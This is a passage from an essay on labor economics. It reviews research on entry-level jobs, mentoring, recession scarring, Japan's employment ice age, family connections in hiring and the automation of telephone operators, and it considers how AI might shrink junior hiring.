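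Feedback also improved the engineers' code. After the company required three office days a week, engineers on teams that could meet in person became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than those on scattered teams. The overall rate was 3.5%. Among engineers new to the company, the difference was 2.7 points. Engineers who had sat with their teams before 2020 also wrote better code during the closures, when they no longer got more feedback than other engineers. This suggests that they had learned something and that reviewers hadn't just been catching their mistakes.

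Sitting together reduced the seniors' own output. They wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month than seniors on split teams, at a company where the average engineer wrote about two. When Emanuel and colleagues presented their findings at the company, one senior engineer called them "a punch in the gut", because she had felt more productive at home and suspected that mentoring less was the reason.

AI could make this trade-off worse. If it doubles what a senior can produce in an hour, an hour of mentoring means giving up twice as much output. AI could also answer the simplest questions in place of seniors. In the interview study *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), 12 of 13 accounts from junior developers describe no longer asking seniors about syntax or which library to use. They still ask about the project's conventions, business rules and design. This saves seniors' time, but about half of the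 feedback lost in the office closures came from follow-up exchanges. If small questions often start those exchanges, juniors who stop asking them would lose the follow-up feedback too.

The retailer lost some of the benefits of its training when engineers left, which is the problem Becker described with general skills. By the end of the closures, almost a quarter of the engineers from teams that had sat together had left for better jobs, compared with a sixth of those from split teams. While the offices were closed, under a third of the company's new engineers were younger than 29, compared with over half before the closures and after the reopening. A change in who applied could explain part of that shift.

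### The first job as a test

A first job also produces information about the worker, and the employer can lose its investment in that information even if the job teaches no skills. Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, tested this in an online marketplace where employers can see workers' past evaluations. She hired 952 randomly selected workers and gave them either brief or detailed public feedback. Getting the job substantially improved their later employment, and so did the more detailed feedback. Because she chose the workers at random, the improvement can't be the result of picking the best applicants.

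Suppose an employer loses $500 by trying out a beginner, and one beginner in four proves so good that their later work is worth an extra $4,000. On average, each trial creates $1,000 of value for $500. But once a good evaluation is public, other employers compete for the worker and drive up their pay by the full $4,000, leaving the first employer with the $500 loss. Beginners often can't offset that loss by accepting lower pay, just as they often can't pay for their training, so employers try out too few of them. Pallais estimates that, under plausible assumptions, her experiment's benefits to the whole market exceeded its cost.

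AI may make a first job more valuable as a test, because other evidence of skill is becoming less informative. In the trial by Balepur and colleagues, students with weak programming knowledge submitted first versions as accurate as those of stronger students when both used the agent. An employer who saw only the finished game couldn't have told the two groups apart. Tests without AI, like the qualifying rounds Yao studied, could restore some of that information for much less than a trial hire costs. They would help beginners without a track record most, although an employer would learn little from a short test about how someone handles a difficult client or a project that goes wrong.

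## Personnel records and cohort studies: promotion, blocked careers and late starts

Two kinds of long-run data help to show whether missing out on an entry-level job still affects people's careers at 45. Personnel records show where people joined a firm and how far they rose. Tax records and surveys let economists compare people who left education in strong and weak job markets. Both kinds of data mostly cover careers from a time when employers still needed beginners.

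### Entry above the bottom

Baker, Gibbs and Holmstrom (1994), in *The Internal Economics of the Firm*, used twenty years of personnel data from one American firm to test Doeringer and Piore's theory of internal labor markets. The firm had a simple, stable hierarchy and many of the personnel policies that the theory describes, but it lacked strict ports of entry, because outsiders joined at higher levels too. In the purest form of the theory, firms hire outsiders only at the bottom, so anyone who missed the bottom job would be shut out for good.

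The firm also had fast tracks, in that people who were promoted quickly once tended to be promoted quickly again. Baker and colleagues think that employees' learning and the firm's gradual discovery of who was good both mattered. A late starter could therefore be hired and still be behind, because the firm had already formed its opinion of others the same age. If fast tracks mainly reflect ability, though, an able late starter should catch up.

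One firm may be unusual, but *Ports of Entry* (Lazear and Oyer, 2002) covers many. It uses records from 1970 to 1990 on almost all white-collar staff at a group of firms that made up about 40% of the Swedish labor market, and it sorts jobs into five levels of responsibility. At the 100 largest firms, outsiders filled an average of 63% of the places at level 2 and 17% at level 5, the highest. Only one of the 100 filled at least three quarters of its places from inside at every level above the lowest.

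Promotion was still common. Among people who had been with their firm for ten years or more, almost two thirds had risen at least one level. But few of the people at level 5 had joined at the two lowest levels. Most had joined at levels 3, 4 and 5, in roughly equal numbers.

So a firm's top people had seldom started in its bottom job, and most had presumably started somewhere else. Lazear and Oyer give the example of universities, where one institution can train an assistant professor whom another later hires as a full professor. Openings higher up can help a person who missed out on an entry-level job at one employer, but they do much less for a generation that missed out everywhere, because someone has to provide the earlier experience.

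In later records from 3,611 private firms in Norway, top jobs were even more open to outsiders. Outside hires filled more than 90% of positions at the lowest level and about 40% at the highest. Only a fifth of new entrants were with the same firm five years later, so most people worked for several employers over their careers.

That openness isn't much help to someone without experience. *Internal and external hiring* (DeVaro, Kauhanen and Valmari, 2019) found that firms in Finland filled vacancies more often by sideways moves than by promotion. Most people who moved sideways came from other firms and stayed in the same kind of work. A junior seeking promotion therefore competes with people who already do that job elsewhere, and so does a 30-year-old trying to get in late.

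What a firm loses by not training juniors depends on why it prefers insiders for senior posts. Insiders may know things about the firm that outsiders don't, or the prospect of promotion may make juniors work harder. Lazear and Oyer found that their data fit both explanations. If inside knowledge is the reason, a firm that stops hiring juniors will have worse seniors later. If the reason is motivation, the firm loses little by hiring seniors from outside, because without juniors it has fewer people to motivate.

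In an American investment bank's records from 2003 to 2009, people promoted into a job performed better for the first two years than people hired into similar jobs from outside, which suggests that knowledge of the firm is valuable. Yet the bank initially paid the outside hires, who had more experience and education, about 18% more. A firm that plans to hire its senior staff later from outside should expect to pay extra for them, and if many firms do the same, that premium could grow until training looks cheap again.

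### Jobs that were never on a ladder

Many jobs offered little or no chance of promotion long before AI. Martins (2015), in *The Diversity of Personnel Practices and Firm Performance*, studied 4,792 Portuguese firms, each with at least 50 employees for ten years or more. The Portuguese employment ministry sorts jobs into eight levels, from apprentice to top management. People who left these firms had stayed for almost eight years on average and had risen only 0.4 of a level. The firms differed widely, and in some, workers rose much further.

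In *Reconsidering Occupational Internal Labor Markets*, Osterman (2024) used a new survey to estimate that 25–40% of employed adults in the United States work in an internal labor market. Their wages were no higher than other workers', but their jobs were better in other respects. The estimate is lower than the old picture of large corporations would suggest, but higher than one would expect if such careers had mostly died out, as is commonly believed. It doesn't count everyone on a career ladder, since a programmer who rises by changing employers may never work in an internal labor market.

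Promotions have also become rarer lately. Revelio Labs' *Your Company's Promotion Intensity Can Have a Major Impact on Your Career* counts internal promotions per 100 employees over a year. The rate rose sharply in the hiring boom of 2021–2022 and fell steadily from 2023 to 2025. Juniors hired during the decline have therefore probably advanced more slowly than those hired just before them. AI may not be the cause, because promotions also slow when few people quit and few positions open up.

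Outsourcing removed the first rung of the career ladder for many low-paid workers, although their work still had to be done. Wilmers and Kimball (2022), in *How Internal Hiring Affects Occupational Stratification*, mention a janitor at Eastman Kodak in the 1980s who eventually became the company's chief technology officer. Their source is a 2017 New York Times article by Neil Irwin, which compared her with a janitor at Apple's headquarters. The second janitor worked for a cleaning contractor, so Apple had no reason to train or promote her.

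The best measurements of outsourcing's effects concern pay. In *The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing*, Goldschmidt and Schmieder (2016) used German social security records to follow food, cleaning, security and logistics jobs that large employers had moved to contractors. Wages in these jobs fell by about 10–15% relative to similar jobs that stayed in-house. They attribute the fall to the loss of the extra pay that the original employers had given their staff. They estimate that outsourcing of cleaning, security and logistics alone explains about 9% of the rise in German wage inequality since the 1980s.

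Those figures don't show how many outsourced cleaners would otherwise have been promoted. Careers like the Kodak janitor's were surely rare even then. But a cleaning contractor employs mostly cleaners and a few supervisors, so its cleaners have few jobs to be promoted into.

Using American survey data from 1995 to 2019, Wilmers and Kimball found that low-paid workers moved up less when employers in their local labor market did more internal hiring than when those employers hired more from outside. Workers in low-paid occupations also gained more from changing employers than from changing jobs within one. According to MIT Sloan's summary, this is because many low-wage workers are in organizations that have few better jobs to offer.

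A bank that fills its senior posts only from its own trainees protects those trainees but shuts out people who never became trainees, so internal promotion isn't good for everyone. If AI shrinks the trainee intake while the bank keeps promoting from within, the same policy will shut out more people.

### When seniors stay longer

A junior employee's career also depends on when more senior colleagues leave. A 2011 pension reform in Italy created a natural experiment on this by suddenly making many older workers wait longer for their public pension. The reform delayed far more senior departures at firms where several employees had been about to retire than at firms where none had.

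Bianchi, Bovini and colleagues (2023), in *Career Spillovers in Internal Labor Markets*, compared how younger colleagues fared at these firms. For each one-year rise in the average retirement age of workers close to retirement, younger coworkers' wage growth fell by 2.5 percent per year, according to NBER's *Wage and Promotion Impacts of Older Workers Delaying Retirement* (2021). The older workers blocked careers only in firms with limited promotion opportunities. Other studies of the same reform have reached somewhat contradictory results, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

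AI could produce a similar blockage. A partner who can do more work with AI and finds it less tiring may retire at 70 instead of 65. A firm may also need fewer partners if each one can handle more clients. In both cases, the smaller number of juniors who are hired would also wait longer for promotion.

If seniors who stay too long slow down the careers of the people below them, as this result suggests, a shortage of seniors should speed those careers up. The Italian data don't test this directly, since the reform kept seniors in their jobs rather than reducing their number.

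### Graduating in a bad year

Economists call a lasting loss from a bad start in the labor market "scarring". They usually measure it by comparing people who graduated in years of high and low unemployment. This comparison is fairly reliable because graduation year depends largely on birth year, which people don't choose, although some students delay graduation when jobs are scarce.

*The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) linked the university records of Canadian men to later data on their earnings and employers. A recession that raised unemployment by five percentage points lowered a new graduate's earnings by about 9% at first. The gap halved within five years and disappeared after about ten.

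For a graduate who would otherwise have earned a flat $60,000 a year, a 9% loss is $5,400 in the first year. If the loss shrinks evenly to zero over ten years, the total is about $27,000, or 45% of one year's pay, which is serious but far from enough to ruin a career.

How the Canadian graduates recovered is more relevant to AI than their average loss. They started at lower-paying employers during the recession and caught up over the following years by moving to better ones. The most advantaged graduates, judged by their university and subject, moved quickly and lost little, while some of the least advantaged never fully recovered.

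Schwandt and von Wachter (2019) found similar results for the United States in *Unlucky Cohorts*, which studied people who entered the labor market between 1976 and 2015, including those who had not been to university. The losses again lasted around ten years, and they were largest for high-school dropouts and nonwhite workers. Government benefits made up for only part of the lost income.

An earnings gap that closes after ten years can open again. In *Socioeconomic Decline and Death* (2020), Schwandt and von Wachter studied Americans who entered the labor market in the deep recession of the early 1980s. In middle age, they earned less than people who had started in better years and were more likely to be divorced. They also died at higher rates from their late thirties onward, from causes that included heart disease and drug overdoses. A study that stopped after ten years would have missed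 these outcomes, and it isn't clear how a bad first few years at work could lead to them decades later.

### The first employer

The unemployment rate affects everyone who graduates in a given year, but a career ladder is specific to an occupation. Studies of particular professions therefore give more direct evidence of what happens to someone who wanted to be, say, an investment banker and couldn't get an entry-level job.

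Oyer (2008), in *The Making of an Investment Banker*, surveyed Stanford business graduates. Those who graduated when the stock market was doing well were more likely to start on Wall Street, and those who started there were much more likely to be there years later. Those who graduated in a bad year mostly didn't switch into banking when the market recovered. Oyer estimated that missing out on investment banking because of a weak market cost a graduate between $1.5 million and $5 million over a lifetime.

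This is many times the loss in the Canadian study, partly because investment banking pays so well. The people who missed out were Stanford graduates who had good alternatives and weren't poor. The result shows that a profession can continue to pass over people who missed out even after it starts hiring again, because by then it can recruit from a newer class.

Academic economists are a second example. To isolate the effect of luck in first jobs, *Initial Labor Market Conditions and Long-Term Outcomes for Economists* (Oyer, 2006) used the state of the academic job market in the year people finished their doctorates, which has little to do with their talent. Economists who started at a higher-ranked institution by luck were more likely to be at a good one later, and they also published more. If a first job were only a label, this luck should have affected where they worked but not how much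 research they did. Better colleagues and more research time probably made them more productive, though a prestigious affiliation may also help to get papers published.

The kind of firm people start in matters in ordinary jobs too. *Career Consequences of Firm Heterogeneity for Young Workers* (Arellano-Bover, 2024) found that young people in Spain whose first employer was larger had higher lifetime incomes, even though most later changed employers. To separate the effect of the firm from the quality of its recruits, the study used variation in how much large firms were hiring when people entered the labor market.

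Step 2 of the argument is about skill, but earnings can also stay low because people lack contacts or a good résumé. Arellano-Bover (2022) measured skill more directly in *The Effect of Labor Market Conditions at Entry on Workers' Long-Term Skills*, using literacy and numeracy tests taken by adults in 19 countries. People who had faced higher unemployment at ages 18 to 25 scored lower at ages 36 to 59. Unemployment at ages 26 to 35 had no such effect.

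So a bad start seems to leave people less skilled decades later, and the first years seem to matter especially. But the tests measured general reading and arithmetic, and nobody has a comparable test of a 50-year-old lawyer's judgment. General skills may be easier to learn in a second-choice job than legal or surgical skills, in which case the tests understate the loss.

### Japan's employment ice age

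Japan is the best-known case of a generation that missed out on entry-level career jobs. Large Japanese companies traditionally hire new graduates as a group each April, train them and promote from within. These "regular" jobs are permanent and full-time. The alternatives are mostly part-time, temporary or fixed-term, and offer little training. After the financial bubble burst at the start of the 1990s, companies protected their existing staff and cut graduate recruitment. People who left education between about 1993 and 2004 became known as the employment ice age generation.

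*Long-Term Effects of a Recession at Labor Market Entry in Japan and the United States* (Genda, Kondo and Ohta, 2010) found that each additional percentage point of unemployment at graduation lowered the earnings of less-educated Japanese men by roughly 5–7% for more than a decade. The effect on less-educated American men was temporary. In Canada, the comparable earnings loss for university graduates started at under 2% per point and was gone after ten years.

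A one-point rise in unemployment means a deeper slump in Japan, where unemployment moves less, so the figures exaggerate the difference. But this less easily explains the contrast in how long the losses lasted, which Genda and colleagues attribute to two institutions. Japanese high schools match their students with employers, and someone who leaves school without a job can no longer use that service. Strict rules on dismissal also make firms cautious about hiring anyone whose record looks weak.

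The comparison suggests that the harm depends heavily on whether employers will hire late starters. American law firms and investment banks recruit somewhat as Japanese employers do, hiring most of their beginners straight from university in annual classes. Software companies have been more willing to hire people who learned to program by an unusual route. A missed year is therefore likely to harm a would-be lawyer more than a would-be programmer, provided both occupations start hiring beginners again.

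Kondo's 2024 book on the ice age generation found that differences in regular employment narrowed as the generation grew older, but that its earnings stayed low. People who graduated in the years just after the ice age earned little more, so the damage wasn't limited to those who graduated during it. In 2019, when most of the generation were around 40, the Japanese government was still trying to move 300,000 of them into regular jobs.

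The ice age also left Japanese companies that had hired few graduates for ten years with few people in their thirties and forties who could run a department or train new recruits, a small version of step 2. Firms got through it by relying on older managers and hiring outsiders in mid-career, a practice they had previously avoided. The shortage was inconvenient, but it did not bring Japanese professions to a halt.

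### Why a recession is an imperfect comparison

Junior jobs come back after a recession. The Canadian graduates recovered because better employers soon wanted people with two or three years of experience, which even weaker employers had given them. If AI takes over junior tasks permanently, junior hiring may not recover, and fewer of the weaker employers may offer graduates a place to learn the occupation.

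How much this matters is easy to see from the $60,000 graduate. The first-year loss is the same $5,400 in every row, and only the speed of recovery changes:

| Recovery | Total loss over 40 years | In years of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Even, over 10 years | $27,000 | 0.45 |
| Even, over 20 years | $54,000 | 0.9 |
| None | $216,000 | 3.6 |

A permanent loss costs eight times as much as one that fades in ten years. Applying the scarring estimates to AI therefore means assuming that the openings will return, which is in doubt.

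In other ways a recession is worse than automation. It hurts almost every industry at once, so a graduate who can't become an accountant can't easily become a nurse or a civil engineer either. The American payroll data show that AI has so far hit some occupations while others kept growing. A graduate who moves early into a growing occupation may lose little income, even though the accounting profession has lost a future senior accountant. Recession studies could therefore overstate the loss to individuals from AI. They could also understate the loss to the occupation, because most follow people's earnings and don't record which skills disappeared.

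A temporary hiring freeze can also be hard to tell apart from a permanent one while it is happening. Employers tend to automate in downturns, when they are cutting staff anyway, and may not rehire for the old tasks afterward. Waiting or taking a stopgap job makes sense if the freeze will end in two years, and retraining makes sense if it is permanent, but someone who graduates into it can't know which it is.

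### Could scarce juniors gain later?

The few people who get in during a hiring freeze may later gain from being scarce, as the lucky members of the "lost cohort" do in the model by Friebel and colleagues. Evidence on the size of generations supports this. Welch (1979), in *Effects of Cohort Size on Earnings*, found that American baby boomers earned less because there were so many of them, especially if they had been to university and early in their careers. Smaller cohorts should therefore earn more. In the recession studies, by contrast, the shortage of experienced people was probably too small and too spread out to raise anyone's pay noticeably.

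Juniors will gain from a later shortage of senior workers only if employers have no better option. Employers could keep older seniors for longer, hire from abroad, or recruit from neighboring occupations, as Japanese firms did when they turned to mid-career hires. AI could also become good enough to do the senior work before the shortage arrives. A junior who enters law in 2026 hoping to profit from being scarce is betting that AI still won't be able to do that work in 2036, which looks unsafe given AI's progress over the last few years.

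If reduced hiring makes experienced workers scarce and raises their pay, only those who were hired benefit. Suppose 100 graduates would all have become lawyers earning $200,000 in their fifteenth year, but law firms hire only 50 of them. Those 50 become scarce and earn $260,000, while the other 50 earn $120,000 in other occupations. The average is $190,000, only 5% lower than before. A study that reported only the cohort's average would show a small remaining loss, although half the group earned 40% less than they otherwise would have and the other half earned 30% more.

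To see this in AI-exposed occupations, researchers will need to look at the spread of earnings within each cohort as well as the average, and at whether the people who got in had better-off parents than those who didn't.

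## Who gets the entry jobs that remain: social mobility and elite reproduction

When a profession hires fewer beginners, a larger share of those it does hire may come from well-off families. That would reduce social mobility, the extent to which people's positions differ from their parents' and are independent of them. It would also increase elite reproduction, in which people at the top pass their positions on to their children or social circle.

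### How scarcity could favor the connected

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a profession has 100 openings a year and 20 go to people with family connections. If openings fall to 60 and employers still give 20 to people with connections, those people's share rises from 20% to 33%, and the number of openings left for everyone else falls by half, from 80 to 40.

The result depends on how well employers protect those 20 places. The table assumes that 400 people without connections apply each year:

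| Connected places | Connected | Open | Connected share | Chance for an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 20 | 80 | 20% | 20.0% |
| All kept | 20 | 40 | 33% | 10.0% |
| Cut by a quarter | 15 | 45 | 25% | 11.3% |
| Cut by 40%, like the total | 12 | 48 | 20% | 12.0% |
| Cut by half | 10 | 50 | 17% | 12.5% |

The connected share rises only if connected places fall by less than 40%. Most of the outsiders' loss comes from the overall cut in places, not from favoritism. Their chance drops from 20% to 12% even if employers cut connected and other places by the same 40%, and fully protecting connected places lowers it by only another two points. Favoritism has a larger effect on who later runs the profession than on outsiders' chances of entry.

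### Jobs at a parent's employer

Family connections are easiest to measure when young people work for a parent's employer. *The Intergenerational Transmission of Employers and the Earnings of Young Workers* (Staiger, 2025) uses linked American census and employment records and finds that 5% of young people start their first stable job at a parent's employer. The figure is 7% for children of the top 1% of earners and 2% for children of the bottom 1%. By age 30, 29% of people have worked for a parent's employer at least once.

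Staiger found that children were five times as likely to start at a firm a parent had recently joined as at one the parent would join within the next few years. This comparison is meant to rule out the possibility that parents and children share an employer just because they live in the same town and have similar skills. The difference implies that connections explain about 80% of the jobs children start at a parent's employer.

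Staiger then estimated how much such a job raises earnings by comparing people whose parents worked at the same firm but who entered the labor market in different years, when the firm was hiring more or less. Starting at a parent's employer raised initial earnings by 24%, and the gain was still 20% three years later. Children of parents in the top 40% of earners gained more than twice as much as children of parents in the bottom 40%. If nobody worked for a parent's employer, the link between parents' earnings and their children's first earnings would be 12% weaker.

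But most of this happened outside the professions. The gains came mainly from people getting well-paid blue-collar jobs instead of unskilled service work. Within the same family, children without a college degree were almost twice as likely as siblings with one to start at a parent's employer.

In *The Intergenerational Transmission of Employers*, Corak and Piraino (2011) followed about 71,000 Canadian men born in 1963. By age 33, about 40% had worked for an employer that had also employed their father. Among sons of the top 1% of earners, the figure was almost 70%. Many of these were teenage jobs. On a stricter measure, 5.6% of all the men, and 15% of the sons of top earners, had the same main employer at 33 that their father had when the sons were teenagers. If the sons had been randomly assigned to employers in the same industry and small region, only about 1.5% overall would have had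 the same main employer as their father. Corak and Piraino couldn't tell how much of the difference came from favoritism and how much came from skills or preferences that sons got from their fathers.

These figures show that connections matter, but step 3 requires them to matter more when jobs are scarce. Staiger's estimates show that connections do not fully protect children when a parent's employer hires little. A child is 2.8 percentage points less likely to start at the parent's employer if its hiring is unusually low (5th percentile) than if it is unusually high (95th percentile), a difference equal to about half the average chance. Other applicants' chances may have fallen by an even larger proportion, in which case the share of jobs going to people with connections would still have risen.

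The closest test comes from Sweden, where youth unemployment rose from under 5% in the late 1980s to over 20% in the early 1990s. Kramarz and Nordström Skans (2013), in *When Strong Ties are Strong*, studied nearly 600,000 people who left education between 1988 and 1995. They compared each person's chance of starting work at a parent's workplace with that of classmates from the same course who had no parent there. Having a parent there raised the chance by six percentage points, from a base of about 0.5%. The effect was larger where unemployment was high, as step 3 predicts.

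Among university graduates, though, high unemployment didn't increase the effect. Only 3.2% of graduates found their first stable job at a parent's workplace, compared with 14% of people who left school after compulsory education. Parents also made more of a difference for people with poor grades. In these data, a parent's workplace mostly helped young people with weak job prospects, and was much less a route into the professions.

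Kramarz and Nordström Skans also found signs that small Swedish firms created extra entry-level jobs in years when an employee's child graduated, which suggests that some connected hires don't take a place from somebody else. But their method doesn't capture cases where a parent uses contacts at another firm, such as a senior lawyer who calls a friend there on their child's behalf, and professional parents may well help their children more often that way.

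### Prestigious schools and shared hobbies

Elite law firms, investment banks and consulting firms hire most of their beginners through universities, so family background can matter even when no one uses personal connections. Rivera (2012), in *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, interviewed 120 people involved in hiring at such firms and spent nine months in the recruiting department of one of them. The firms chose a list of universities, usually from national rankings, and students elsewhere had little chance. Anyone at a listed university could apply, and recruiters screened résumés by grades and leisure activities.

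More than half of the evaluators ranked "fit" as the most important criterion at the interview stage, above analytical thinking and communication. They used the word to mean similarity to the firm's existing staff in interests, background and manner, and distinguished it from being good with clients. About four fifths asked themselves whether they would enjoy being stuck in an airport with the candidate, or a similar question. They justified this by pointing to the long hours, and said the work needed few specialized skills that the firm couldn't teach.

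Hiring for fit didn't always favor the same class of applicant. Rivera showed evaluators an invented résumé that listed lacrosse, squash and rowing. A recruiter at a law firm that saw itself as rough-and-tumble rejected it because of those sports, while a recruiter at a traditional investment bank liked it because of them. But both recruited from universities that admitted few students from poor families.

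In an experiment described in Contexts' *Class and Gender in Hiring for Elite Jobs*, Rivera and András Tilcsik tested the effect of class more directly. They sent invented applications to 316 law offices for summer jobs that often lead to permanent ones. Résumés that suggested an upper-class man received a callback 16% of the time, compared with about 6% for those that suggested a lower-class woman. The two groups differ in gender as well as class, so the gap does not measure class bias alone.

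Fit could matter more in hiring if there are fewer entry jobs. Suppose 150 applicants pass a firm's first screen and the firm chooses among them on fit. It rejects a third of them if it has 100 places and 60% if it has 60. The firm could instead raise its grade requirement or set a harder test, and then hiring might depend less on manner. Consulting firms already ask candidates to solve a business problem in the interview. Rivera did her research in 2006–2008, when elite firms were hiring large classes, so we can only guess how they will choose smaller ones.

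### Paying for the wait

When entry-level jobs are scarce, family money matters more, even if employers treat every applicant alike. A graduate with a 20% chance each month of getting a job in their chosen profession would wait five months on average. If the chance falls to 10%, the average wait doubles to ten months, and at $2,000 a month in living costs the graduate needs $20,000 instead of $10,000. Graduates whose parents can pay will keep trying, while others will take whatever job comes first.

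Friedman and Laurison (2019), in *The Class Ceiling*, found this pattern in Britain and called the family money behind it the "Bank of Mum and Dad". They interviewed 175 people at an accountancy firm, a television broadcaster and an architecture firm, as well as self-employed actors. One working-class actor compared his career to "skydiving without a parachute", while actors with savings could work a little and wait for good parts. The advantage is probably largest where early careers are unpaid or insecure, as in acting or in journalism, where recruits have come from a narrowing range of social backgrounds.

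Class background continued to matter after people were hired. In Britain's top occupations, people from privileged families earned about £6,400 a year more than those from working-class families. The differences that Friedman and Laurison could measure explained only about half the gap. Part of the rest seems to come from senior staff picking juniors to promote. A partner at the accountancy firm they studied admitted that the person who had done best under him was the one "most like me".

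The class ceiling found in Britain also exists in Norway. In *Family Wealth and the Class Ceiling*, Toft and Friedman (2021) found that people from working-class families face one in Norway's upper class, which they defined as 3.8% of the population.

These studies provide better evidence about who advances than about who gets hired. But they make it less likely that hiring fewer juniors, and giving each one more attention from a senior, would help them all equally. The juniors who resemble that senior may get most of the benefit.

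### When an elite degree helps only some graduates

Evidence from Chile suggests that admitting more students from ordinary families to elite universities isn't always enough to improve social mobility. *Elite Colleges and Upward Mobility to Top Jobs and Top Incomes* (Zimmerman, 2019) studied three business-focused degree programs at the country's two most selective universities. These programs admitted 1.8% of college students, who later accounted for 41% of the top management and board positions at publicly traded companies and 39% of the top 0.1% of incomes.

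The programs admitted applicants who scored above a strict cutoff. People just above it were nearly identical to those just below it, so later differences between the two groups show the effect of admission. On average, admission led students to hold 44% more leadership positions later and made them 51% more likely to reach the top 0.1% of incomes.

All of this gain went to men from expensive private high schools, whose chance of a top income rose by 69%. The effect was close to zero for women and for men with similar scores from other schools. Career choice and dropout rates don't explain the gap, since most applicants went into business whatever their background, and women completed the programs more often than men.

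Friendships formed at university are a likely reason. After admission, men from private schools became more likely to run the same company as a classmate who was also from a private school. They did not become more likely to do so with classmates from other backgrounds, or with people who had taken the same program a few years earlier. If the degree had worked mainly by teaching useful skills, this pattern would have no obvious explanation.

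Elite medical programs were about as selective and led to similar average earnings, but women and less wealthy men gained a lot from admission to them. Admission removed the gap by family background in the chance of reaching the top 10% of incomes. A doctor's career probably depends less on knowing the right people than an executive's does.

If AI does most of the technical work in law or accountancy, seniors may spend more of their time winning clients. Those careers could then resemble Chilean business more than Chilean medicine, and skill at the work would help someone without contacts less than it does now. This is an untested guess about how the professions will change.

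### Which juniors have lost most so far

Hosseini and Lichtinger provide some of the only evidence from the period since ChatGPT's release. They used a language model to sort juniors' universities into five tiers, from globally elite institutions to ones with minimal entry requirements, and repeated their comparison of AI-adopting firms with other firms for each tier. Junior employment at adopting firms fell most, relative to other firms, among graduates of middle-tier universities. It also fell a lot for the second and fourth tiers, and fell least for the most and least prestigious universities.

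The top half of this pattern is consistent with elites protecting their own. In 2022, juniors from the most prestigious universities held the jobs most exposed to AI, with an average exposure score of 0.52, compared with 0.43 for the middle tier. If only exposure mattered, they should have lost the most. Their contacts or the name of their university may have protected them. Skill could also explain it, since their predicted average salary was about $86,000, compared with $64,000 for the middle tier. They may have done harder work that AI couldn't yet replace.

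Elite protection doesn't explain why graduates of the least prestigious universities lost less than the middle tier, because they have little of it. Their jobs were the least exposed, with an average score of 0.39, and the cheapest to keep, at about $52,000 a year. The lower exposure may explain their smaller losses. The pattern therefore looks more like a squeeze on graduates of respectable universities who were starting ordinary office careers than a simple transfer of jobs from poor to rich.

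The effect on the mix of juniors is probably small so far. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 juniors went to top universities, 60 to middling ones and 20 to the least selective. If the middle group shrinks by 9% and the other two by 4% each, the top and bottom groups' shares each rise from 20% to 20.6%.

University prestige is also only a rough guide to family background. These data count a scholarship student at Harvard as elite, but not a millionaire's child at a weak university. The studies that measure parents' jobs or earnings all follow people who started work before generative AI, so they can't show whether AI has made entry-level hiring more or less dependent on family. Staiger's records end in 2018, and the Canadian, Swedish and Chilean records end earlier.

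Researchers could test step 3 by extending records like Staiger's to people who entered the labor market after 2022. If it is right, the share of new hires with high-earning parents should have risen more in industries where AI cut junior hiring than in other industries. The comparison would have to account for who applied, because students from poorer families may be the first to give up on a shrinking profession.

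### How AI could help outsiders

AI could also improve social mobility by providing some of the help that well-connected families give their children. A lawyer's daughter can ask at dinner what a contract clause does or how to prepare for an interview, and a student whose parents never went to university can now ask an AI system. Hosseini and Lichtinger report that, in experiments, generative AI consistently raises productivity on a given task most for less experienced and less skilled workers. The customer support agents described earlier are an example.

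However, junior employment has fallen at firms that adopted AI, which suggests that being more productive doesn't guarantee anyone a job. Richer students can use AI too, so the gap between them and poorer students narrows only if AI replaces the help that families give. The gap could widen if AI is most useful to people who already know what to ask.

Outsiders might be able to start their own firms instead of finding an employer. Suppose a small consulting practice used to need three juniors at $60,000 each, so the founder had to find $180,000 a year before the first client paid. If software can do that work for $10,000, many more people can afford to start. This should help most in fields like programming, where customers can try the product without knowing who made it, and least in law or auditing, where a founder needs a license, experience and clients who trust them. But established firms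 get the same cheap software, and a founder with no income for the first year still needs savings or help from their parents.

Third, employers may rely less on credentials. A prestigious degree is useful to them partly because it helps them quickly reduce thousands of applications to a manageable number. If AI can assess a work sample from every applicant at almost no cost, employers would no longer need that shortcut, and they would at least consider the work of a talented applicant from an unknown university.

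But AI also makes those samples less reliable, because weak applicants can use it to submit work as good as strong applicants' work, as in the programming experiment by Balepur and colleagues. An employer who can't trust work done at home may rely more on the name of the university or a colleague's recommendation, and both favor people who already have advantages. Supervised tests without AI, open to applicants from any university, would avoid this problem, but a firm that can easily fill 60 places from ten famous campuses has little reason to pay for them unless its competitors find better recruits elsewhere.

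## Occupations that lost their entry-level jobs before

Machines eliminated some entry-level jobs long before AI. American telephone companies and railroads both lost the jobs where most of their beginners started, and records cover the years that followed in both cases. The useful questions are what eliminated these jobs, what replaced them, who then paid for training, and who entered the occupations.

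### Telephone operators

Before telephones had dials, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1920, about 4% of young, white, American-born working women did this job, according to *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024). Most soon left, and internal memos at AT&T, which ran most of the network, describe turnover of up to 40% a year. But some women stayed for decades and became senior operators, at a time when few jobs open to women could lead to a career.

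Telephone companies trained beginning operators themselves. A photograph in the Telecommunications History Group's *Photographs, Operators* shows a class in Denver in 1910, when recruits had to learn switchboard technique and deportment before handling calls. *No Longer a Toy*, an early newspaper item, describes a training school run by the telephone company that served Colorado and six other western states.

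Mechanical switching let customers place local calls themselves by turning a dial. AT&T wanted it mainly because manual switching became more complicated as the network grew. A network of 1,000 telephones has about 500,000 possible connections, and one of 10,000 has about 50 million. Dial service reached 32% of AT&T's telephones in 1930 and 60% in 1940.

Cities switched at different times, partly for reasons unrelated to their labor markets. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not get it until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross used these differences in timing to measure how automation affected young women's work. They took census data from 1910 to 1940 for 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, where the whole city usually switched at once. They compared the 261 cities that had switched by 1940 with the rest,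 using difference-in-differences. City size was by far the best predictor of when a city switched, so they allowed larger and smaller cities to follow different trends.

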